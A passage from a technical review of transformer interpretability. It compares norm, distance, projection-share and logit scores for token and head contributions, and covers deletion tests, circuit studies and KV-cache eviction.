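Cunningham and Muça Cirone also compared head outputs with and without the first token's vector. They defined a cone of directions around the average later token that contains 90% of the later tokens' value vectors. Short outputs lay outside this cone when the first token's vector was present, but moved inside when that vector was set to zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone interpret this as evidence that the first token stops many small attention weights from adding up to a meaningless drift in the cone's direction.

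Much of this result follows from the geometry. Once the first token's vector is set to zero, only a positively weighted sum of the later tokens' vectors remains. If those vectors lie inside a cone narrower than a half-space, their sum does too. The comparison shows that the first token changes the direction of short outputs, but not that the model benefits from the change. Rotating the first token's vector without changing its length would test more directly whether it matters that this vector points opposite to the others.

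## Why the scores rank heads and layers differently

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token. To rank heads, an analyst can score each head's output as one vector, or score each token's vector separately and add the scores. With the norm and distance scores, these two methods can rank the heads differently. The analyst also needs to compare all the heads with the same output vector.

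### Shares within one head and across heads

Suppose an attention block has two heads that read the same two tokens, A and B:

- Head 1 adds (0, 6) from A and (1, −5) from B, which makes (1, 1).
- Head 2 adds (1, 0) from A and (3, 0) from B, which makes (4, 0).

The block's output is (5, 1). The lengths of head 1's two vectors add up to 11.10, compared with 4 for head 2's. But head 1's vectors nearly cancel, so its output has a length of only 1.41, while head 2's output has a length of 4. Adding up the tokens' norm scores therefore ranks head 1 above head 2, and measuring the length of each head's output reverses the order.

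The projection shares also depend on which output we use:

| Vector | Length | Share of its head's output | Share of the block's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in head 1 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.23 |
| B in head 1 | 5.10 | −2.00 | 0 |
| A in head 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| B in head 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Averaging the within-head shares over both heads gives 1.63 for A and −0.63 for B. Adding up the shares of the block's output gives 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B, which reverses their order. Head 1 dominates the within-head average, and its shares are large only because its output is short.

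Within-head shares add up to 1 in every head, as attention weights do, so they can't rank heads. For that we can use shares of the block's output, which here are 0.23 for head 1 and 0.77 for head 2. Each head's share is the same whether we score its output directly or add up the scores of its tokens' vectors.

For one measurement, Cunningham and Muça Cirone used the head's own output instead of the block's, to keep other heads from interfering. They divided each token's share by its attention weight and found a correlation of 0.949 between the result and the token's cosine to the head's output. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, because the divided share is the cosine multiplied by the relative norm.

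### What BERT's vectors consist of

Mickus and colleagues split BERT's vectors into embedding, attention, MLP and bias terms. The attention term covers all heads in all layers, so they didn't compare individual heads. They measured the projection shares on 10,000 English sentences from European Parliament proceedings.

The input embedding supplied most of the vector in the early layers but only 0.045 of it at the last layer. The attention term averaged no more than 0.3 at any layer, while the MLP term was 0.4 or above in most layers. The biases were the largest term at layer 11.

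Part of the MLP term's lead may come from the order of operations. Each layer's MLP block adds its output after the attention block does, so in BERT the MLP output goes through one fewer normalization. Mickus and colleagues think this probably affects the size of the MLP term.

They also tested how much information each term carries by trying to use one term, or a sum of several, to recover masked words, tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, and find names of people, places and organizations. The scores below are percentages. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows F1, which combines precision and recall.

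| Task | Attention term only | MLP term only | All four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words, BERT's own output layer | 39.6 | 1.4 | 57.3 |
| Masked words, newly trained output layer | 49.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Word senses, trained classifier | 66.7 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
| Names, trained classifier | 32.9 | 30.8 | 32.3 |

The MLP term has the larger projection share, but the attention term does better in three of the four rows. For word senses, leaving out the MLP term raises accuracy slightly, from 66.0% to 66.7%. A trained classifier can pick up information that BERT itself doesn't use, so the first row is the closest to what the model does. In that row, the MLP term alone reaches only 1.4% accuracy, but adding the biases to it raises accuracy to 48.8%, a dependence that can't be seen by scoring each term separately.

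### How far the shares carry over to other models

Mickus and colleagues studied one pretrained model and two fine-tuned versions of it. Mickus and Vázquez then trained six translation models to see whether such measurements are related to a model's quality, and whether they stay similar when training is repeated. Three of the models translated from Russian to English and differed only in their random starting point. The other three translated from more languages. Mickus and Vázquez tested all six on the same 19,425 pairs of Russian and English sentences.

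The researchers compared pairs of saved versions of each model from different points in its training. They checked whether changes in a term's length ratio or cosine went along with changes in BLEU, which scores translations by their overlap with a reference. The cosine of the term that brings in the source sentence tracked BLEU well, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.72 (ignoring signs) in the three Russian models. For the bias term's cosine, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.41 in the same models.

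Even the high correlations are weak evidence that the geometry explains quality, since geometry and quality both change during training. For single sentences, the correlations between the source term's cosine and COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, fell to between 0.14 and 0.18.

If the training data determined the geometry, the three Russian models should have developed more similarly to one another than to the other models. The published p-values support this at the 0.05 level for the length ratios of four of the five terms, but for the cosines of only two. With another decomposition, which traces each vector back to the source text, the target text or the biases, none of the six tests reached that level. Although there were only three repeated runs, they show that a component's share in one trained model doesn't reliably predict its share in another. The projection share may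 be less reproducible than the norm score because it also depends on the cosine.

### Whether layers erase what came before

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the same two quantities for whole layers in several newer models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, on school math problems. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream entering the layer, and calculated the cosine between the output and that stream. They interpreted a cosine near zero as the layer adding a new feature, a positive cosine as strengthening existing features, and a negative cosine as erasing them.

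In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative length dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then largely negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again at about where the relative length dropped.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) located this last sign change in twelve Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using three sets of questions that ranged from everyday language to contest math. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, the cosine turned positive between 56% and 75% of the way through the layers. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter math model on school math problems, at 43%. Neither harder questions nor training on long chains of reasoning moved the point consistently.

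These cosines compare a layer's output with the stream before the addition, whereas the projection share compares it with the stream afterwards. The signs can therefore differ. If r is the relative length and k the cosine, the layer's projection share of the new stream is

(r² + rk) / (1 + 2rk + r²)

A layer output that points somewhat against the incoming stream still has a positive share of the result if it is long enough. For example, with k = −0.2, the share is 0.03 when r is 0.3 and −0.01 when r is 0.1.

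A negative cosine is also weak evidence of erasure. Csordás and colleagues note that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a cosine with the whole stream doesn't correspond neatly to particular features. They also note that when a layer erases one feature and adds another, the cosine shows only the erasure. A cosine can even be −1 when a layer just shrinks every feature equally, for example by outputting −0.06 times the stream. Later blocks receive a normalized copy of the stream, so this shrinking removes no information and only gives later additions more weight.

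*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested for erasure more directly by comparing the outputs of different layers. Over about 100,000 tokens, the outputs of neighboring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

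If the outputs of two neighboring layers are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. To check that the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the first layer's output, the second layer's output often pointed in the direction of the missing vector, partly replacing it.

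They then calculated how the second layer responds to small changes in the fifty directions where the first layer's output was strongest, which together covered at least 15% of its variance. The responses clustered around two values, one where the second layer cancelled the change completely and one where it amplified the change by about half. Simple shrinking would have affected all directions alike. So some layers do erase, but selectively, and they mainly erase output from the layer just before. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they haven't tested this.

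A score taken right after a layer's addition is therefore partly out of date one layer later. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so studies of GPT-2's heads may understate how much layers cancel in newer models.

Relative length is an unreliable way to rank layers. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, they found that layers in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on predictions for later tokens. But these layers were as important as earlier ones for predicting the next token, even though their outputs are much shorter relative to the stream. Later layers don't make smaller relative changes in every model. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers make larger relative changes than the early ones.

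### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita rank heads by how often each head appears in information flow routes, the network of connections that their program keeps for each prediction. At an attention block, the program first drops every token's vector whose distance score is below the threshold. It then rescales the remaining scores, adds up those that connect the same two positions, and applies the threshold to the totals.

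A head counts as active in a text if at least one of its tokens' vectors survives. Its rank depends on how often it is active across many texts.

Scoring each token's vector separately can miss a head's contribution. In the two-head example without the residual vector, both of head 1's vectors have a distance score of zero, so head 1 would never appear in a route. If we scored each head's whole output instead, head 1 would get 0.33 and head 2 would get 0.67. Real residual vectors are long, which makes overshoot rarer, but a head that spreads its output over many tokens could still be left out because each part scores below the threshold.

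The same choice favors MLP blocks. Ferrando and Voita found that MLP blocks generally score higher than heads, which they attribute to scoring the MLP output whole but splitting the attention output into many parts.

They compared their routes with a circuit in GPT-2 Small, meaning a set of components that together perform a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had found this circuit, which has 26 heads, by replacing heads' outputs and observing the effect. In the task, a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just as John is handing something to the other person, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases.

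With a threshold of 0.03, the routes consisted largely of heads from this circuit, but they also included several heads outside it that were active in nearly every sentence. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the activation frequencies for similar sentences with three different names, where no name is the obvious answer. Wang and colleagues had used such sentences as their replacements, so their method could find only heads that behave differently in the two cases. A generic head may still be necessary for the prediction. For example, heads that attend to the previous token are in the circuit, but they appeared equally in the routes for both kinds of sentence.

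In another task, the results depend on the choice of contrast. The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 32. An earlier study used sentences whose first year ended in 01 as the contrast. The routes for these sentences contained much the same heads as those for the original sentences, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid 00. When Ferrando and Voita changed the ending to 00, the heads for comparing numbers became less important. They conclude that interventions depend too much on the analyst's choice of contrast. But their own method also needs a contrast to separate task-specific heads from generic ones.

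The main practical advantage is speed. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, while an automated search by intervention took 8 minutes. This let Ferrando and Voita examine ordinary text in Llama 2-7B, where heads that attend to the previous token were nearly always by far the most important in their layers. Some heads that ranked near the bottom on general text ranked at the top for addition problems, so a head's average rank may not show how important it is for a particular task.

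The overlap with the circuit supports the distance score, but Ferrando and Voita didn't run the same procedure with norm scores or projection shares. So the overlap can't show that the distance score finds the circuit better than the other scores would.

### Heads that lower the right word's logit

Some heads in the circuit reduce the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found them by replacing a head's output with its output for a sentence with three other names, while keeping the inputs of all other heads unchanged. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on) greatly reduced the preference for the right name, so they called these heads name movers. Replacing the output of head 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, so they called these heads negative name movers.

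Name movers and negative name movers both attend to names in the text. Wang and colleagues calculated the vector each head would add if it gave a name all its attention, and which words that vector would favor. For the name movers, the name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the vector's sign first, and the name was then among the top five 98% of the time. These heads therefore lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. *VISIT* (2023), which translates heads' outputs into words, likewise found a low probability for "Mary" in the negative heads' outputs.

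It is unclear why a model would learn this. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads keep it from being overconfident, because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists this explanation only as a hypothesis. Later researchers described a more general behavior called copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that appears earlier in the text and the model is already predicting. According to Patrawala and colleagues, some researchers suspect it contributes to self-repair.

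To compare the scores such a head would get, suppose the first coordinate of the final stream is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the second represents everything else in the stream.

| Summand | Norm share | Distance score | Projection share | Logit contribution, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover, (3, 1) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Negative name mover, (−2, 3) | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.22 | −2 |
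| Everything else, (2, 6) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Total, (3, 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The norm score and the projection share both rank the negative head above the name mover. The norm score doesn't show that the two heads have opposite effects. The negative head's projection share is positive because its output aligns with the rest of the stream, even though it opposes "Mary". Its distance score is low but still positive. Only the logit contribution shows the opposition, and to use it an analyst must already know which two words to compare.

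If the negative head added (−2, 0) instead, and everything else added (2, 9), the total would be the same. The negative head's projection share would then be −0.06 and its distance score would be zero. Information flow routes would drop the head even though it strongly affects the answer, and would also drop any earlier component that reached the prediction only through it.

A negative logit contribution could also come from a head that only erases an earlier vector, as in GELU-4L. Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence than the contribution alone. They replaced each head's output with its output for other names, so a head that always added the same vector would have shown no effect. Their test with single names also shows that the suppression follows the name the head attends to, but it doesn't rule out that these heads partly cancel what the name movers add.

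The circuit also includes backup heads that no score from an ordinary run would rank highly, because they add little in the direction of the right name while the name movers are working. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, these backup heads started copying the name.

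## Experiments that delete highly ranked tokens

Two scores can both describe a sum accurately but rank different tokens highest. Researchers usually compare such rankings by deleting the tokens that each score ranks highest and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. In the main deletion tests, the norm score did worse than the distance score and the projection share, but none of these tests compared the distance score with the projection share.

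### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class after reading the text x, and let r be the tokens that a score ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 when we delete the highest-ranked fifth of the tokens, and to 0.80 when we keep only that fifth. The first drop, 0.60, is the comprehensiveness, and the second, 0.10, is the sufficiency. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident when the highly ranked tokens were deleted.

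Both results depend on how many tokens we delete, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. The tests use only the order of the tokens, so two scores with very different values get the same result if they rank the tokens in the same order.

We can run both tests on the worked sum. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the final vector and the model chooses between word 1 and word 2, whose output directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Word 1 then has a probability of 0.88. In this example, deleting a token subtracts its vector and changes nothing else.

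| Score | Top two tokens | Comprehensiveness, top one | Comprehensiveness, top two | Sufficiency, top one | Sufficiency, top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm score | b, c | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Distance score | a, d | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Projection share | a, b | 0.38 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Logit contribution, word 1 minus word 2 | c, a | 0.76 | 0.86 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

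The logit contribution does best because it uses the same two output directions as the prediction. The other three scores don't use them, so their results depend partly on luck. The distance score beats the projection share in the two-token test only because d happens to favor word 1 and b word 2. If the prediction depended on the sum of the two coordinates instead, deleting b would do the most damage and the norm score would win the one-token test. The tests are therefore informative only when a score keeps winning across many texts.

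### Distance against length

Ferrando and colleagues made the first direct comparison of distance and length when they introduced ALTI. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four datasets. In three of them, the model classifies reviews as positive or negative. SST-2 contains short sentences, while IMDB and Yelp contain longer reviews. In the fourth, the model predicts whether a hidden verb in a Wikipedia sentence is singular or plural.

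ALTI multiplies the layers' score tables, which adds up the contributions along every path from a word to the position that the classifier reads. Suppose a two-layer model's classifier reads position 1. In the second layer, position 1 takes 0.6 of its vector from itself and 0.4 from position 2. In the first layer, the word "bad" supplies 0.1 of position 1 and 0.5 of position 2. The final score for "bad" is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

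For the comparison, Ferrando and colleagues combined norm scores across layers in the same way. They first used a Euclidean version of the distance score, so that both methods measured length alike, and then Manhattan distance. The table shows comprehensiveness, with the averages for RoBERTa and DistilBERT calculated from the published figures.

| Model and data | Norm score | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
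|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.221 |
| BERT, verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| RoBERTa, average of all four | 0.160 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| DistilBERT, average of all four | 0.185 | 0.276 | 0.314 |

The Euclidean distance score did better than the norm score on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On SST-2 with BERT, for example, it improved sufficiency from 0.180 to 0.045.

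Most of the improvement came from replacing length with distance, and the rest came from using the Manhattan measure. Averaged over the four datasets, the first change accounts for 92% of the total gain in comprehensiveness for BERT, 66% for RoBERTa and 70% for DistilBERT. BERT's share would be 87% with the higher Yelp figure (0.255) in the paper's main results. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the Manhattan measure helps BERT least because BERT's vectors are less anisotropic than those of the other two models.

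Part of the gain in the first step may come from clipping rather than from direction. The distance score clips some contributions to zero, and a zero in any layer cuts off every path through it. Norm scores are almost never exactly zero, so multiplying twelve tables of them gives some credit to nearly every word. Multiplying projection shares in the same way, with their negative values clipped, would help separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that test.

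ALTI also did better than every gradient method in the paper. It beat integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, by 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency. However, ALTI measures contributions only up to the classifier's input vector, so it gives a word the same score whether the word supports the predicted class or another one.

### Signed vectors that reach the classifier

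*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) stores a separate vector for each input token at every position, to keep the information that ALTI discards when it reduces each vector to a number. These vectors add up to the model's vector at that position. Attention moves them between positions with its weights frozen, and normalization divides each one by the divisor computed from the complete vector. The method splits each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and each token's vector.

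MLP blocks need an extra step because they apply a non-linear function. For each neuron, DecompX divides the output by the input and multiplies every token's part of the input by that ratio. Take a neuron that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If one token supplies 3 and another supplies −1, the input and output are both 2 and the ratio is 1, so the tokens' shares are 3 and −1. If they supply 1 and −3, the output and the ratio are zero, so both shares are zero, even though the second token switched the neuron off. The shares always add up to the neuron's output, but other ways of dividing the output would also satisfy this.

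Finally, the token vectors pass through the classifier in the same way. Each token gets a positive or negative logit contribution for each class, and these contributions add up to the class's score. The method has then traced the logit contributions back to the text.

Modarressi and colleagues used BERT to compare DecompX with ALTI and GlobEnc, which combines norm scores across layers. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them, since BERT's training inputs contained many masks. Besides SST-2, they used MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and HateXplain (hate speech). The table shows the fall in the predicted class's probability, averaged over different numbers of masked tokens.

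| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc (norms) | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with MLP blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI (distances) | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX with norms as final scores | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

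DecompX performed best on all four datasets. It also did well when the researchers masked the lowest-ranked tokens. With only its top 10% of tokens left, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64% from 92.89%, compared with 7.34% for the next best vector-based method.

To test how much the signed class scores matter, the researchers left out the classifier and ranked tokens by the lengths of their final vectors (fifth row). The result on SST-2 fell from 0.627 to 0.288, which is worse than plain GlobEnc. Carrying full vectors through every layer therefore didn't help on this dataset when the last step reduced them to lengths. The drop on MNLI was much smaller, from 0.703 to 0.591.

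This change removes both the direction that represents the predicted class and the sign along it. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their class scores would remove only the sign, while ranking them by their projection onto the final vector would keep a sign but ignore the class. The paper includes neither test, so its results support signed scores for a particular class but don't show whether the general projection share would work as well.

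The table also weakens the case for measuring distance instead of length. GlobEnc with MLP blocks beats ALTI on MNLI and nearly equals it on QNLI, and integrated gradients beats ALTI on both. ALTI has a clear advantage only on SST-2 and HateXplain. Those two tasks involve judging a single text, as did three of the four in the ALTI paper, whereas MNLI and QNLI involve judging the relation between two texts.

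*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to text-generating models. It divides each neuron's output among the tokens with a softmax, so every token gets a positive share. In Llama-2-13B, its ranking had higher comprehensiveness than attention and gradient methods on factual prompts and on the Mary-and-John task. Sufficiency was similar for all methods, with attention slightly ahead. The comparison didn't include norm or distance scores.

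Hong and colleagues also projected the token vectors onto a learned direction that separates true from false statements. They gave models questions along with false information and masked the tokens that contributed most to the false side. On one dataset, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 10.2% to 43.1%, while an earlier method that masked the same number of tokens reached 25.7%. Their method did better than the earlier one in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were two Qwen2 models tested on TruthfulQA.

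### Shortened prompts

If a score identifies the tokens that matter, a model should still perform well when the rest of the prompt is deleted. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FRUGALPROMPT*, using GlobEnc and DecompX to score tokens with small BERT-type models. They kept the top 80, 60 or 50% of tokens and gave the shortened prompts to five larger models. The tasks included sentiment on IMDB, questions about short stories, and the GSM8K math problems, with 1,000 examples each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when half the tokens remain.

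| Model | Sentiment, GlobEnc | Sentiment, DecompX | Questions, GlobEnc | Questions, DecompX | Math, GlobEnc | Math, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.1 | 86.8 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 93.8 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.8 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 61.9 | 15.8 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.9 | 62.7 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 27.7 | 46.3 |
| o3-mini | 93.2 | 64.1 | 78.5 | 68.6 | 33.2 | 53.3 |

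The norm-based method did better on sentiment and questions, whereas Modarressi and colleagues found the opposite for BERT. The signed method did better on math, although accuracy on math fell steeply with both methods.

The controls make the sentiment result look even stranger. If DecompX's ranking were useful, the half of the tokens it ranked highest shouldn't give lower accuracy than the half it ranked lowest. With o3-mini, the highest-ranked half gave 64.1% accuracy, the lowest-ranked half gave 69.6%, and a random half gave 89.3%.

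The way Raiyan and colleagues applied the scores may explain this. They scored each sentence separately, rescaled that sentence's scores to between 0 and 1, and then ranked the tokens of the whole text together. A negative review can contain a sentence that BERT would classify as positive. If DecompX explained each sentence's own predicted class, the praise in that sentence would rank as high as the complaints elsewhere. Norms don't refer to a class, so they would avoid this problem. Raiyan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

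The results are weak evidence about which score better describes a model's computation. The scores came from BERT, while the predictions came from other models, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the tokens important to BERT are also important to those models. GlobEnc and DecompX also differ in how they combine layers and treat MLP blocks, not only in their use of signs. The study is better evidence that someone who wants to shorten a prompt can't assume the method with the best deletion results on BERT will select the best words for another model.

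### Projection share against length

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the projection share in 2026 on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They compared four scores, each of which adds something to the one before:

- the attention weight
- the norm score
- the norm score divided by the length of the layer's attention output
- the absolute projection share of that output

In each layer, the experiments set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, leaving the text and the attention weights unchanged. This removed those tokens' summands from the head's output but didn't enlarge the remaining ones, whereas recomputing the softmax without those tokens would have. Later layers computed their attention from the altered vectors. The tokens stayed in the residual stream at their own positions, so they could still affect the model there. Zeroing the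 value vectors tests the summands more directly than deleting words does.

One experiment removed different proportions of the vectors and measured the rise in perplexity on GSM8K. Of all the scores tested, projection share produced the largest rise when its top-ranked tokens were removed and the smallest when its bottom-ranked tokens were removed. This was true for all four models at every removal rate. Attention weights performed worst. Dividing the norm score by the output vector's length helped a little, and including direction helped most.

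Cunningham and Muça Cirone interpret the small gain from the division as a sign that each head's influence on the layer's output matters. But at any one position, the divisor is the same for every head, so it can't change how the heads compare there. It changes the ranking within a layer only through the average over positions, where it gives more weight to positions with short outputs.

Another experiment removed low-ranked vectors from Llama-3.1-8B during tasks such as MMLU's exam questions, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions and Winogrande's ambiguous pronouns. The model kept its normal accuracy up to a higher removal rate when the vectors were ranked by projection share than when they were ranked by the other scores.

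Projection shares add, which helps explain why they work well when an experiment deletes many vectors at once. In the worked sum, b and c are the two longest vectors, but removing both takes away only 10% of the output along its own direction, because they nearly cancel. Removing a and b, which have the two largest absolute shares, takes away 120%.

### Other data, other rankings and attention sinks

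The researchers repeated the perplexity test with three changes, one of which was to replace GSM8K with FineWeb-Edu. On FineWeb-Edu, the order of the four scores stayed the same, except that attention weights behaved differently in DeepSeek-7B at low removal rates.

Next, they ranked the vectors of all layers together instead of removing the same proportion from each layer. The projection share still did better in most cases, but by a smaller margin, and the results became erratic for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, which both have several attention sinks. Equal shares in two layers can also affect the prediction differently, because each share is a fraction of its own layer's attention output and some layers affect the prediction more than others. The projection share is therefore more reliable for comparing vectors within a layer than across layers.

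The main test protected sinks by keeping every token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with the first token's. The last change lifted this protection. Removing the top tokens by attention weight then made the models collapse immediately, while removing the top tokens by projection share damaged them more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most important tokens.

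This conclusion reverses the rule of comprehensiveness, which rates a score highly when removing its top-ranked tokens does a lot of damage. By that rule, attention weights did best here. The collapse is evidence that the sinks matter to the model, even if they carry no meaning from the text. The bottom-ranked removals also support this, because most of the scores ranked Qwen3-8B's additional sinks low, and removing them hurt the model early.

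Protecting the sinks from deletion is defensible if the aim is to find which words of the text matter. But then the finding that the projection share is the best of the four measures applies only to tokens that are not sinks.

The experiment also doesn't test the signs of the shares, because it ranks tokens by absolute share. Ranking by signed share might even do more damage, since removing a positive and a negative summand together partly cancels the effect on the output. The four scores tested don't include the distance score, so we can't use the experiment to compare ALTI with the projection share. Each outperformed the norm score in separate tests, but those results aren't comparable either, because one set of tests deleted words from classifiers' inputs and the other zeroed vectors inside text-generating models.

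### Unusual inputs

All these tests run a model on inputs or internal states that were rare or absent in training. Deleting the highest-ranked fifth of a review's words may disrupt a model's prediction simply because the remaining text is no longer proper English, so a large fall in probability can reflect the damaged text more than the importance of the deleted words.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much results depend on whether the other tokens are deleted or replaced. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. In an illustrative example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72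 if the other words are deleted and 0.61 if they are replaced with unrelated words, so the two words preserve 79% of the difference between the full-text and empty-text predictions in the first case and 39% in the second.

Replacing tokens instead of deleting them can reverse a test's conclusion. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, tokens with high attention beat random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the better result. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of method moved five across the threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence.

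When tokens were deleted, 18 of 56 English results were worse than random, mostly for gradient-based rankings. Detecting such failures requires a random baseline. The ALTI comparison of the norm and distance scores has none, so we know that distance did better than the norm but not whether the norm did better than chance. The study by Basu and Chakraborty covers attention and gradients, not the three scores for summands, and doesn't show that ALTI's advantage would disappear if tokens were replaced instead of deleted. The DecompX experiments partly test this because they used masks, and ALTI still beat the norm-based GlobEnc on all four datasets.

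The soft version of the tests weakens tokens at random instead of deleting a fixed set. Each token's embedding survives with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text and can do better on the test for that reason alone. To correct for this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. Tests that delete a fixed percentage of tokens don't have this problem, but a soft comparison of norm, distance and projection shares would, because clipping gives many tokens a score of exactly zero.

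Huang and Chan also distinguish between tests that recompute attention after the change and tests that keep the original attention weights. The second kind matches the three scores better, because the scores describe a sum with fixed weights. The ALTI experiments recompute attention in every layer, while the masking by Cunningham and Muça Cirone keeps the weights within a layer, so the change affects attention only from the next layer on.

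## Removing tokens from a model's attention cache

Engineers can delete tokens to save memory when they run language models on long texts. A model generates text one token at a time, and at each step every attention head needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Later tokens can't change these vectors, so the program computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache (KV cache), which grows with every token. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Phi-3-mini, a small model whose weights take up about 7 gigabytes, while its cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 gigabytes.

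One remedy is eviction, dropping most of the stored tokens and continuing with the rest. Most eviction methods score each stored token and drop those with the lowest scores. Some of these scores are closely related to the norm score and the projection share, so eviction experiments are a practical test of both.

### The exact effect of dropping one token

Suppose a head attends to n tokens with weights p_1, …, p_n and value vectors v_1, …, v_n. Its output, before the output matrix, is

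a = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + … + p_n v_n

(Here a is the head's whole output, not the vector a of the worked sum.) If the program drops token j, the softmax has one term fewer to divide by. Each remaining weight p_i becomes p_i / (1 − p_j), so that the weights again add up to 1. The new output is

(a − p_j v_j) / (1 − p_j)

Subtracting the old output gives the change:

(a − p_j v_j) / (1 − p_j) − a = p_j / (1 − p_j) · (a − v_j)

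The calculated change in a head's weighted sum of values when tokens are removed from the cache is exact as long as the head's query and the remaining keys and values stay the same. Multiplying this change by the output matrix gives the change in what the head adds to the residual stream.

Without rescaling, dropping the token would change the output a by p_j v_j, whose length is the norm score. With rescaling, the change is proportional to the difference between a and v_j instead of to v_j. Dropping a token therefore changes the output only if the token gets attention and its value differs from the output.

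If two tokens have the same value vector v and a weight of 0.5 each, the output a is also v. Each token has a projection share, norm share and distance score of 0.5. But a − v_j is zero for both tokens, so dropping either one doesn't change the output. The remaining token gets all the attention and supplies the same vector.

### Contribution and irreplaceability

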